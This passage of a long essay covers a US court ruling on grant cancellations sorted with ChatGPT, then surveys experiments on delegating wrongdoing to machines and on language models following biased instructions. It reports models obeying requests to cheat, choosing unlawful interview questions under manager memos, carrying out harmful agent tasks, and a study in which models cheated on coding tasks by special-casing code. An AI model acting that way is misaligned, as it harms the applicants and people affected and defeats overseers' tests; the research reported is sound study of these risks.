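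ChatGPT returned yes for *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. Its explanation mentioned gender-based violence and "marginalized voices". It also returned yes for a whaling museum that wanted to build an exhibition around a whale skeleton. The museum had described the planned experience as "inclusive", and ChatGPT replied that this was "aligned with DEI principles". It returned yes for the Boston Symphony Orchestra's plan to digitise old concert recordings, and its explanation was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promoted diversity.

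The answers about the museum and the orchestra look like plain mistakes. Fox later confirmed under oath that the answer about the film was what he was looking for.

### How the answers became cancellations

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into lists of grants, under the heading "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings. He sent the lists to McDonald, the head of the endowment and the official with legal authority over its grants. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had produced the explanations, and testified that he did not think AI was suitable for the job. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some of them made no sense.

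On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April McDonald replied that DOGE should spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

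Fox then drafted the termination letters and sent them from an address outside the endowment, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. McMahon called the signature a "fig leaf". One version of the letter said that the endowment was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda and that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked whether any recipient had complied. It didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so recipients learned the general political purpose but not why DOGE had picked their projects. Earnest's rejected borrowers had faced a similar problem when staff chose a reason from a menu that left out the real one.

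DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon counted 1,057 that DOGE had marked as related to DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. The final lists mixed ChatGPT's answers with staff ratings, so the 1,057 may include some grants that staff had flagged.

DOGE also cancelled most of the grants that ChatGPT did not label as DEI. Of the 1,477 cancelled grants, 1,057 had the label and about 420 did not. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so the 40 grants that were kept presumably had no label either. On that basis, DOGE cancelled about 420 of 460 unlabelled grants, or 91 per cent, and all of the labelled ones. For many recipients, the label probably affected the recorded reason for cancellation more than the outcome.

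It would have mattered more under the original plan. Wolfson testified that he first understood the review to be about DEI, and that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear they also meant to cancel grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. McMahon held that cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration also violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech and political association.

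### The defence that ChatGPT did the classifying

According to McMahon, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any unlawful classification. In the passage she quotes, its lawyers made the milder claim that Fox had only used the tool to bring out the context of the grant descriptions and inform the rationale. Neither version helps the government much, because Fox either did the classifying or adopted ChatGPT's classifications.

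The judge compared the argument to a catchphrase of the comedian Flip Wilson, whose character Geraldine excused her behaviour by saying "The devil made me do it." She reasoned that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, decided that any connection to DEI would count against a grant, and then used the answers to choose which grants to cancel. She added that courts punish lawyers who file briefs containing citations invented by AI, even though those lawyers could make the same excuse.

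How DOGE used the answers mattered most. Fox called them an "intermediary step", which would be a reasonable defence if he had reviewed them. But neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had read an explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant. The ruling therefore leaves some room for this defence when an operator really does review a system's output. Records of staff overruling the software would support it, although overruling a few answers for show would not make the rest lawful.

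This reasoning establishes who was responsible, but not what anyone intended. An official who adopts a thousand answers without reading them may not know what they contain. Fox's testimony removed most of that doubt. He agreed that the film about Jewish women belonged in the DEI category because it focused on Jewish culture and on women's voices within it. Asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans after the Civil War, he said, "It's focused on a singular race." He also admitted that he had done nothing to ensure ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

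The same official wrote the prompt, pasted in the descriptions, copied out the answers and sent the letters. With Harbor's leasing assistant, by contrast, the transcripts could not show whether Harbor or its vendor PERQ had written the refusal. The plaintiffs did not sue OpenAI, and McMahon had no reason to consider whether a vendor could share the blame. Her ruling is a trial court's decision about the government's duties under the Constitution, which generally does not bind private employers or landlords.

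### The defence that government may choose what it funds

The government's other main argument was stronger. It said that nobody has a right to public money for their speech and that a new administration may spend according to its own priorities. The Supreme Court has often agreed with the first point. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it upheld rules that kept federal family-planning money away from programmes that offered abortion. The Court said the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and had not punished anybody for a viewpoint.

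McMahon gave two reasons why that case was different. First, Congress had set the limit on family-planning money, but it had told the endowment to support work on minority cultures. Second, the official who made the family-planning rules had legal power to do so, while Congress had given DOGE no power over the endowment's grants. She also found that the endowment funds private speech and does not use its grantees to speak for it. Its standard terms have recipients state that their views do not necessarily represent those of the endowment.

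She left a new administration free to set lawful priorities for future grants within the endowment's statute. If officials put a similar question to a language model about new applications, the objection that they were taking back money already promised would no longer apply, but the objections about viewpoint and protected traits would remain.

### The equal-protection ruling

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to give people equal protection of the law. McMahon listed three ways the government can violate this requirement. It can openly classify people by a trait such as race, apply a neutral rule in an intentionally discriminatory way, or adopt a neutral rule for a discriminatory purpose and harm a group with it. The 1979 "because of" or "in spite of" test applies to disputes about neutral rules. She treated this case as an open classification, which the government must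 justify whatever its motive, so a court does not need to establish hostility.

She found that DOGE had classified grants by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Classifications by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion must pass the strictest test in American constitutional law, which requires a compelling purpose and a rule closely fitted to it. The tests for sex and sexual orientation are somewhat easier to meet. She held that the government failed all these tests, and that the cancellations did not even meet the standard for ordinary policies, which requires only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

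Her evidence came partly from the "Detection Codes", several of which named groups directly. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by a legal advocacy group, notes that the DOGE officials ran no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". That makes it hard to believe the implication of Fox's testimony about the Colfax film, that the officials objected to any focus on a single race.

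McMahon found more evidence in ChatGPT's explanations. In hundreds of them, the only reason for a yes was that the project concerned a particular group. For example, the whole explanation for one project was that it focused on the history and experiences of a Black community.

Two projects about veterans came close to a paired test. One planned discussions of the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT returned yes because the project would recognise their contributions. The other planned discussions of war literature with veterans and residents in West Texas, and ChatGPT returned no because the project focused on veterans. The descriptions differed in more than ethnicity, so the comparison is less controlled than Wendy Pincus's two applications to iTutorGroup.

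The list of grants that DOGE kept is weaker evidence, though the judge also relied on it. DOGE kept projects on Victorian poets and a German theologian, and apparently none about Indigenous Americans. But it kept only 40 of roughly 1,517 grants. If 50 of the 1,517 concerned Indigenous Americans, a random selection of 40 would include none of them about one time in four.

The government denied using protected traits, so it asked for the lenient standard. It said it wanted to reward merit, reduce waste and end preferential treatment. Many opponents of DEI regard such programmes as discrimination against people outside the favoured groups. McMahon replied that the record contained no evidence that any plaintiff had received preferential treatment, and that DOGE had not compared the merits of any projects. She also quoted a Supreme Court decision from a week earlier, in which the majority said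 that the Constitution almost never permits government to discriminate by race. The Court had ruled against a voting map that Louisiana drew to help Black voters, and McMahon applied its reasoning to an administration that was trying to end DEI.

The judge gives little attention to the fact that the prompt and the word searches sorted projects by subject, not by the race or sex of the grant recipients. A white historian would have lost a grant to study a Black community, while a Black historian might have kept one to edit George Washington's papers. The judge does not compare the traits of those who lost grants with the traits of those who kept them. Disparate treatment usually depends on the trait of the person treated worse, or sometimes of someone associated with them. Cancelling research because it concerns Black people may well deserve the same condemnation, but a claim on that basis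 is less familiar, and the government could argue this on appeal.

The equal-protection argument also does not fit every cancelled grant. The American Historical Association's *Memo of law in support of motion for summary judgment* (2026) claimed only that "many" of the cancellations violated equal protection. The orchestra lost its grant because of a bizarre reading of DEI, and no protected trait was involved. For projects like that, the case against cancellation rests on the rulings about free speech and DOGE's lack of authority.

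### From 27 documents to the prompt

At first the plaintiffs knew little about how DOGE had chosen the grants. In July 2025, the same judge provisionally blocked the cancellations, mainly on free-speech grounds, before anyone had told the court about the use of ChatGPT (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

When a federal agency defends a decision in court, it normally has to produce the documents it based the decision on. The government produced 27 documents, all from the endowment. None showed who had selected the grants or how, and none mentioned word searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that these could not be the whole record. She ordered the government to add to it and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence from everyone involved.

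The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, including the prompt, the answers, the "Detection Codes" and the emails between Fox and McDonald. The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned McDonald, Wolfson and both DOGE officials under oath. McMahon concluded that the court had received false assurances that the first set was complete, and that the government had not searched for documents in good faith. The public learned the details on 6 March 2026, eleven months after the cancellations, when the plaintiffs filed the evidence with their request for judgment without a trial, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS, AHA and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

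The learned societies added their equal-protection claim only after they had seen this evidence. They could allege viewpoint discrimination from the start because the President had announced that he wanted to end DEI grants, but they needed the spreadsheets to allege that DOGE had sorted projects by race and religion.

The prompt proved what Fox had asked, in his own words, but it was limited as evidence because it named no protected trait, and DEI is not one. ChatGPT's answers showed how the question worked in practice, and Fox's testimony showed that he agreed with some of them. Without the answers, the government could have said that the question concerned a set of policies, not anyone's race. The questions and answers survived because Fox had kept them together in a spreadsheet. If he had saved only a list of grants to cancel, the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence.

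Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were lost. The learned societies asked the judge to penalise the government for the loss, but she refused. She said that they had won without the messages because the record was already "damning enough", and that they had not proved anyone deleted messages to keep them from the plaintiffs. Fox testified that he had used Signal only to coordinate and had done the real work by email and on government phones.

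The uniform process also helped the plaintiffs sue together. American courts allow a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, only if the claims share an important question that can be answered for everyone at once. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a sex discrimination class action against Wal-Mart because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. The government argued that McMahon would likewise have to examine each grant to see whether it involved DEI. She answered that the label's accuracy didn't matter, because DOGE had marked every grant with that label for cancellation. A joint case would have been harder to bring if a panel of reviewers, each with a different idea of what DEI meant, had read the applications.

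Kleinberg and colleagues argued that software makes discrimination easier to prove if the law requires operators to keep and disclose their records, and this case supports both parts of that claim. The records contained much that the termination letters had left out, but obtaining them required a lawsuit, a judge who refused to accept the first set of documents, and well-organised plaintiffs with lawyers.

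### A public goal and an obscured method

The case is only a partial example of hidden discrimination, because the administration had announced its goal. The President's orders named DEI, and in May 2025 DOGE boasted online that it had cancelled the grants and that future ones would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". In court the government did not dispute that it had ended grants because it thought they related to DEI. The case therefore does not fit Barocas and Selbst's idea of masking, which requires someone to hide the intention.

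The officials did obscure how they had cancelled the grants. Recipients got a form letter with McDonald's name on it, McDonald did not know where the explanations had come from, and the first record in court left out the whole selection process. There is no finding that anyone chose ChatGPT as a disguise. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE wanted to act quickly, before government employees could stall, and that wish is enough to explain why it used a chatbot to sort more than a thousand grant descriptions.

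It is harder to say whether the officials meant to disfavour particular groups. The most favourable account is that they wanted to end a set of policies, and ChatGPT, given no definition, treated any mention of a minority as an instance of those policies. Fox's testimony and the "Detection Codes" count against this account, because he had chosen code words such as "tribal" and "gay" himself before he used ChatGPT in the review. McMahon called DOGE's use of race punitive, but her approach did not require her to decide whether Fox or Cavanaugh disliked anyone. The proven facts are that the officials deliberately excluded a viewpoint and knowingly used protected traits to find it.

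Much of the ruling therefore concerns matters other than discrimination against groups. One long part explains why DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, and another treats DEI as a viewpoint that the government may not punish. Neither objection would apply in the same form to an employer who used a similar prompt to reject job applicants. Employment discrimination laws, which concern the applicants' own traits, would apply instead.

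### The order and the appeal

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and permanently barred it from enforcing them or cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. The Authors Guild (2026), a writers' association and one of the plaintiffs, said this reinstated every grant. But the order does not require the government to pay immediately, and recipients may need to bring a separate case to enforce payment in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the United States. The ruling imposes no personal penalty on Fox or Cavanaugh, whom the plaintiffs sued only in their official roles.

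The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, is now considering whether canceling grants for studying race, gender and other protected traits violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. It does not appear to have ruled yet. The learned societies had filed an earlier appeal in August 2025 over claims McMahon had dismissed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

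If the appeals court rejected only the equal-protection ruling, the order could still stand on free speech and on DOGE's lack of authority. The government also argues that disputes over cancelled grants are contract disputes that belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which could undo the order without any decision about discrimination. It cites two emergency orders from 2025 in which the Supreme Court sided with it, at least in part, over other grants. McMahon replied that the plaintiffs were relying on the Constitution, not their grant agreements, and that the Court of Federal Claims cannot decide such claims. If higher courts disagree with her, her rejection of the ChatGPT defence could lose its legal force without anyone having shown that it was wrong.

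## Experiments on people who hand a wrongful task to a machine

Fox might have condemned the same projects if he had needed to read each application and write every reason himself. The court could not find out, because nobody can rerun his decision without ChatGPT. Researchers can make that comparison with volunteers by having some use a machine and others do the task themselves. Most of these experiments concern cheating for money, so they bear on discrimination only by analogy. Other experiments test whether onlookers blame people less for harm done through a machine, and several of those concern discrimination.

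### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning as many US cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

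The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four versions of the task. In three of them, a simple program did the reporting on the participant's instructions.

| Version | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter a false number | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Write a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" | about 75% |
| Examples | Choose training data with reports higher than the rolls | about 50% |
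| A goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

The drop to 15 per cent looks more dramatic than it is. The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for people who chose at random among the three sets of examples. Köbis and colleagues also compared the totals that participants' reports would have produced, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held.

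### Why a vague goal is the easiest to deny

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. Writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" requires stating the lie. Participants who picked a set of examples only chose from a menu, and because the sets showed ten rolls but just five reports, they couldn't be sure of everything the program would do. Those who used the dial chose a respectable aim and left the program to work out how to reach it, so they didn't have to think about any particular false report.

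The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. The researchers asked participants about guilt and other moral feelings afterwards and found no clear pattern. Some participants may have taken a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission to use it, although the result held when the researchers changed the labels.

A landlord can choose among the same methods. He can write a rule that rejects applicants from three districts, train the software on the files of tenants he liked, or tell it to find tenants who will cause the least trouble. Only the rule records whom he wants to keep out. If he gives the software only the goal, his denial would also be more plausible than the participants', because they could earn more from the die only by reporting falsely, whereas software can reduce trouble by legitimate means such as checking rent records. But a vague goal works less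 well for a landlord determined to exclude one group than for one who would tolerate that result, since the software may find that the group's members pay on time.

Operators can also delegate a wrongful task by choosing a supplier. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick who would report for them after seeing each candidate's past reports. Participants preferred dishonest candidates, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An employer could discriminate this way, without writing any instruction, by trying several vendors' products and buying the one whose shortlist he likes best.

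### Who carried out a dishonest request

People can instruct a language model in the same words they would use with a person. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human helper and a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with similar rates for the human helper and the language model.

The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for each report that matched what the writer wanted, but many still refused to cheat. By contrast, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. When the researchers swapped the two sets of instructions, the models still complied and many of the people still refused.

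The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A tax of 35 per cent of the declared income went to the Red Cross. This time, participants asked machines to be slightly more dishonest than human helpers, wanting machines to declare 83 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human helpers. The models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across both games, human helpers complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating.

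If this carries over to discrimination, an operator who replaces staff with a language model loses the people most likely to refuse an order or report it, as William Evans did with the program at St George's. However, Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

The researchers also tested three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting dice is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting them. They placed each either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 responded to all of them. In the dice game, the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. An operator who wants a dishonest result has no reason to add such a ban, so a vendor would have to add one for each kind of task.

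These figures describe models that the researchers used in January 2025, and newer models vary widely. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often 44 model versions cheated on a coding task, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, cheated in 80 per cent of its trials, and Claude Opus 5, from the following month, in under 2 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in every trial. Taking a shortcut in code is different from obeying a dishonest person, and both differ from obeying a biased hiring instruction, which other researchers have tested directly. Still, the 98 per cent figure may not apply to current models.

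### From dice to people

People might be more reluctant to discriminate through a machine than to cheat through one, because a rejected tenant is an identifiable person, while cheating at dice for an extra 25 cents has no victim the participant can picture. But someone who thinks the exclusion is justified feels no guilt to escape, and wants deniability mainly as protection from a court. Participants in the dice game, who were American volunteers on a paid survey website, had no such need for protection because nobody could punish them for cheating. No experiment appears to have offered people several ways of excluding a group through a machine and counted how many used each.

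Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that players cooperated more when they handed their choices to artificial agents, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But the same article cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of another person. The task and the interface probably matter more than whether people use a machine.

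### Whether blame moves with the decision

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher studied delegation where punishment was possible. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decider, a deputy and two recipients. The decider could split 20 points equally, or give himself and the deputy 9 each and the recipients 1 each. He could also let the deputy choose. One recipient could then give up a point to take as many as seven from the others. Each point was worth three Swiss francs, so the stakes were much higher than in the dice game.

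Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the deputy chose it, the decider lost only 1.31 points and the deputy lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have anticipated this, since 56 per cent delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice on average.

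Another version of the game more closely resembles the use of software. The decider could leave the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, he lost 2.98 points, against 4.64 if he had chosen that split himself. The die cut his punishment by about 36 per cent, whereas delegating to a deputy had cut it by about 70 per cent. The recipients couldn't punish a die, so they directed more of their punishment at the decider. An operator with an outside vendor may avoid more punishment than this, because the vendor can take blame as the deputy did. An operator who secretly steers the software may also avoid more, because the recipients in Zurich knew the die followed the stated odds, while the people affected by his software don't know he is influencing the result.

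Oexl (2013) found in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* that deciders escaped some punishment even when they delegated to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The powerless deputy was then punished more than if the decider had chosen directly. A caseworker or letting agent who passes on a decision that others have already fixed may be in a similar position. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting blame?*, however, recipients punished both the decider and a spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson announced the unfair decision and there was room to shift blame. Garofalo and Rott traced this to how spokespersons delivered the news.

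### Outrage at a biased program

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied discrimination directly in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Most participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening rated them lower. Half read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and half that a self-learning program had. They then answered questions on scales from 0 to 100.

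| Question | Program | Person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the rater motivated by prejudice? | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| How outraged are you by the discrimination? | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| How outraged are you at the company? | 65 | 60 | no reliable difference |
| Is the company liable for intentional discrimination? | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment with 225 to 770 people. The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

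The outrage result calls for some caution because an initial sample of 240 people showed no significant difference and the researchers then recruited more, which raises the risk of a false positive. However, they had publicly registered the extension beforehand, and five further experiments on race, age and sex found the same effect. Effect sizes ranged from 0.80, among 122 people, to 0.26, in a British sample of about 1,500. Small samples often give inflated estimates, so the true effect is probably nearer the bottom of that range. The effect also appeared among staff at Norwegian technology firms, and was largest among those who claimed to know most about AI.

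It was reasonable for participants who excused the program to infer less prejudice, because the scenario described a self-learning system and gave no sign that anyone had steered it. Bigman and colleagues do not call the reaction irrational. In another experiment, they told some participants that the program came from a firm known for treating women badly. Outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was then 5.83, practically the same as the 5.85 for a human discriminator. It was 5.52 when participants knew nothing about the programmers, and 4.96 when the firm was run by women and paid both sexes equally. A prejudiced operator would therefore benefit from the public's leniency only while people had no reason to suspect its motives.

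### Why the organisation may gain little

The third row of the table matters most to an operator. Before participants learned of any discrimination, they were already more outraged at a company that screened applicants by program (24 out of 100) than at one that used a specialist (11). Learning of the discrimination raised their outrage less at the company with the program, but that outrage did not end up lower than at the company with the specialist. When Bigman and colleagues showed people both kinds of company side by side, people blamed the one with the program slightly less.

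Larger studies of public bodies also found that using an algorithm gave little protection from blame. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. The childcare-benefit scandal may have made Dutch respondents unusually alert to algorithmic discrimination. But Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found no leniency among Americans either. Their participants read about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver, and the driver then killed a pedestrian. Participants in the first two samples blamed the judge slightly more for following an algorithm's advice than for deciding alone, and in a third sample the algorithm made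 no difference. Some respondents thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up the duty to judge. The scenario involved an honest error, not discrimination.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that unfairness and harm increased blame for the designers and users of an AI system but hardly affected blame for the system itself.

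These results are compatible. People see less prejudice in a program and get less angry at what it did, but they generally still hold the organisation responsible. The liability result in the table fits this because that question was specifically about intent. Blaming the machine may therefore help an operator most where a claim depends on showing a prejudiced motive. The participants in the liability experiment were all men judging a case about women, and they answered a short questionnaire without hearing evidence or arguments as a jury would.

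Outsourcing an algorithm may protect an organization from blame more than developing it in-house. Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that people held a public body more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if it had obtained it from outside. The Dutch tax service built its own model, so it could not have benefited from this, but a landlord who buys screening software could.

Most of these experiments measured how onlookers reacted, and the people a program excludes may react differently. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when a program discriminated against women than when a person did, while the difference among women was smaller and statistically borderline. Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti (2026) found in *Like Human, Like Algorithm* that members of protected groups reacted more negatively when a program seemed to sort people into social categories as a human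 would, including when it did so through a proxy. That reaction depends on knowing how the program worked, and Earnest's rejected borrowers and the Dutch parents did not know.

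## Experiments on biased instructions and hidden preferences in language models

In the dice experiments, three of the four language models obeyed 98 per cent of requests to cheat fully. Models might refuse more often when asked to exclude a group of people, because developers train them to avoid discrimination. Experiments on hiring and lending suggest that an operator can still use written instructions to make many models discriminate. Training can also give a model a preference that it does not report when asked. An outsider's chance of noticing either depends mostly on whether she sees only the model's answers, or also its prompt, internal workings and training data.

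### Who writes the instructions and who can read them

A language model receives text from several sources. The company that developed the model provides general rules. An operator adds a system prompt, such as an instruction to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. The user's message comes last and might be an applicant's CV. Models are supposed to prioritize the developer's rules over the operator's instructions, and the operator's over the user's, but they often fail to do so in long conversations.

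*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) explains that each party writing instructions for a model usually sees only its own. A software firm may build a hiring product on another company's model and sell it to an employer, who adds further instructions. The employer may never see the software firm's prompt, and the applicant sees neither set of instructions. Asking the chatbot doesn't reliably reveal them. Microsoft's cloud service has suggested a prompt that tells the model to decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". An honest firm might want such a prompt to protect its product, but it also keeps applicants from reading a biased instruction.

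Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message, to test whether the placement mattered. The models then described other groups and ranked four cases for scarce help in each of 40 scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain an unjust status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but it described centrists neutrally when the user's message did. In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped its second- and third-ranked patients depending on where it was told that the user was Black.

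The comparison is imperfect because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message said only "I am" followed by the group. That extra instruction may explain part of the difference. The experiment also varied who was asking, not who was being judged, and it never told a model to treat anyone worse. It therefore shows that a sentence the user can't see may change a decision, but it doesn't show how readily models obey a biased order.

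### Memos that ask for unlawful questions

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) came closer to testing that. The researchers collected 200 interview questions, 50 of which they classed as unlawful under American federal law and official guidance, such as "Are you pregnant?" Nine licensed attorneys reviewed the list and agreed with about 87 per cent of the unlawful labels. The researchers then had 18 language models each choose 25 questions for an interview. A model that chose at random would pick about six unlawful ones, or 25 per cent.

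When the models knew only the job, its duties and its working conditions, none averaged more than 6.6 per cent. The researchers then added one of four memos:

- a hiring manager wanted to know about candidates' home lives and health;
- a senior manager mentioned the hiring guidelines but asked for an assessment of the whole candidate;
- a company policy made certain personal areas a mandatory part of the assessment;
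- an insurer required candidates to have no pre-existing medical conditions.

The policy and insurance memos had the largest effects. Under the policy memo, the share of unlawful questions chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from zero to 63 per cent, or about 16 of the 25.

The memos had little effect on other models. Under the insurance memo, 42 per cent of the questions chosen by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were unlawful, compared with 0.6 per cent for its later GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 showed no measurable increase under any memo. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. However, Nghiem and colleagues scored a refusal as zero unlawful questions. A low score could therefore mean either that the model chose lawful questions or that it refused, which would alert the operator's staff.

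The policy memo swayed people too. Of the questions that human resources professionals chose, 1.2 per cent were unlawful without the memo and 11.6 per cent with it. Nine of the 18 models exceeded the 11.6 per cent rate. The human figures come from groups of about 40 people, who faced no real applicant or employer.

A short reminder that named the relevant laws lowered the professionals' rate to 1.9 per cent. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rate over the four memos from 36.9 to 1.2 per cent. Adding the full legal text made almost no further difference, which suggests that the models already had the legal information and needed a prompt to apply it.

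The results provide more evidence about disability than about race. When given the memos, the models chose a given question about disability or genetic information roughly three times as often as one about race or colour. Two of the memos mentioned health, and an employer can more easily give a practical-sounding reason for asking about health or childcare than about race. Asking an unlawful question also differs from rejecting the person who answers it, although some of the attorneys regarded certain questions as evidence of discriminatory intent.

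### Open requests to discriminate

There is less evidence on blunter instructions. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six openly available models 332,044 real job adverts from an Indian government website. For each advert, the model was asked to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. About 2 per cent of the adverts stated a preferred sex, and the models mostly followed it. Their agreement with the stated preference scored between 55 and 92, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Across all the adverts, Llama 3.1 declined to choose 6 per cent of the time and the others at most 1.5 per cent. The models were all fairly small and dated from around 2024, and the question itself prompted them to choose by sex.

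In *SafePro*, Zhou, Jangam and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as agents that could search the web, run code and edit files. They wrote 275 professional tasks with a harmful request built in, 43 of which concerned discrimination or bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 did something unsafe in 22 per cent of all tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76 per cent. There is no separate rate for discrimination, and we cannot work one out from the overall rate. Haiku's 22 per cent is about 61 tasks, which could include all 43 discrimination tasks or none.

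Zhou and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each instruction was unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash identified 73 per cent of the harmful ones, but when it was simply given the tasks to do, it avoided the harm in only 33 per cent. The corresponding figures were 82 and 44 per cent for GPT-5-mini, and 92 and 78 per cent for Haiku. A model can therefore carry out an instruction that it would classify as harmful if asked. These results suggest having one model check instructions before another acts on them. The choice of checker matters a great deal, however, because two smaller models built for such checks caught only 51 and 11 per cent of the harmful tasks.

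No published test appears to measure how often the latest models refuse a plain order to reject applicants of one race. Results for milder requests suggest that the refusal rate would depend heavily on the model.

### Bias that nobody ordered

Several experiments found gaps between groups even when the model had no biased instruction, so a gap alone is not good evidence that someone told the model to discriminate.

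Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate almost removed differences in how it treated CVs that varied only in the candidate's apparent race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this, then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The instructions against bias stayed in place, but the gap in interview rates grew to up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

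A preference for Black or female candidates may surprise readers who expect software to repeat old prejudices, but choosing someone because of race or sex is still disparate treatment. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also reports that 29 models, tested on 177 occupations, favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

In mortgage lending, the gap disadvantaged minorities. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model saw every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. In New York, Llama 3.1 refused 54.7 per cent of the applications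 from Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 34.0 per cent of the same applications with the white neighbourhood's figures. Mistral's model showed almost no gap.

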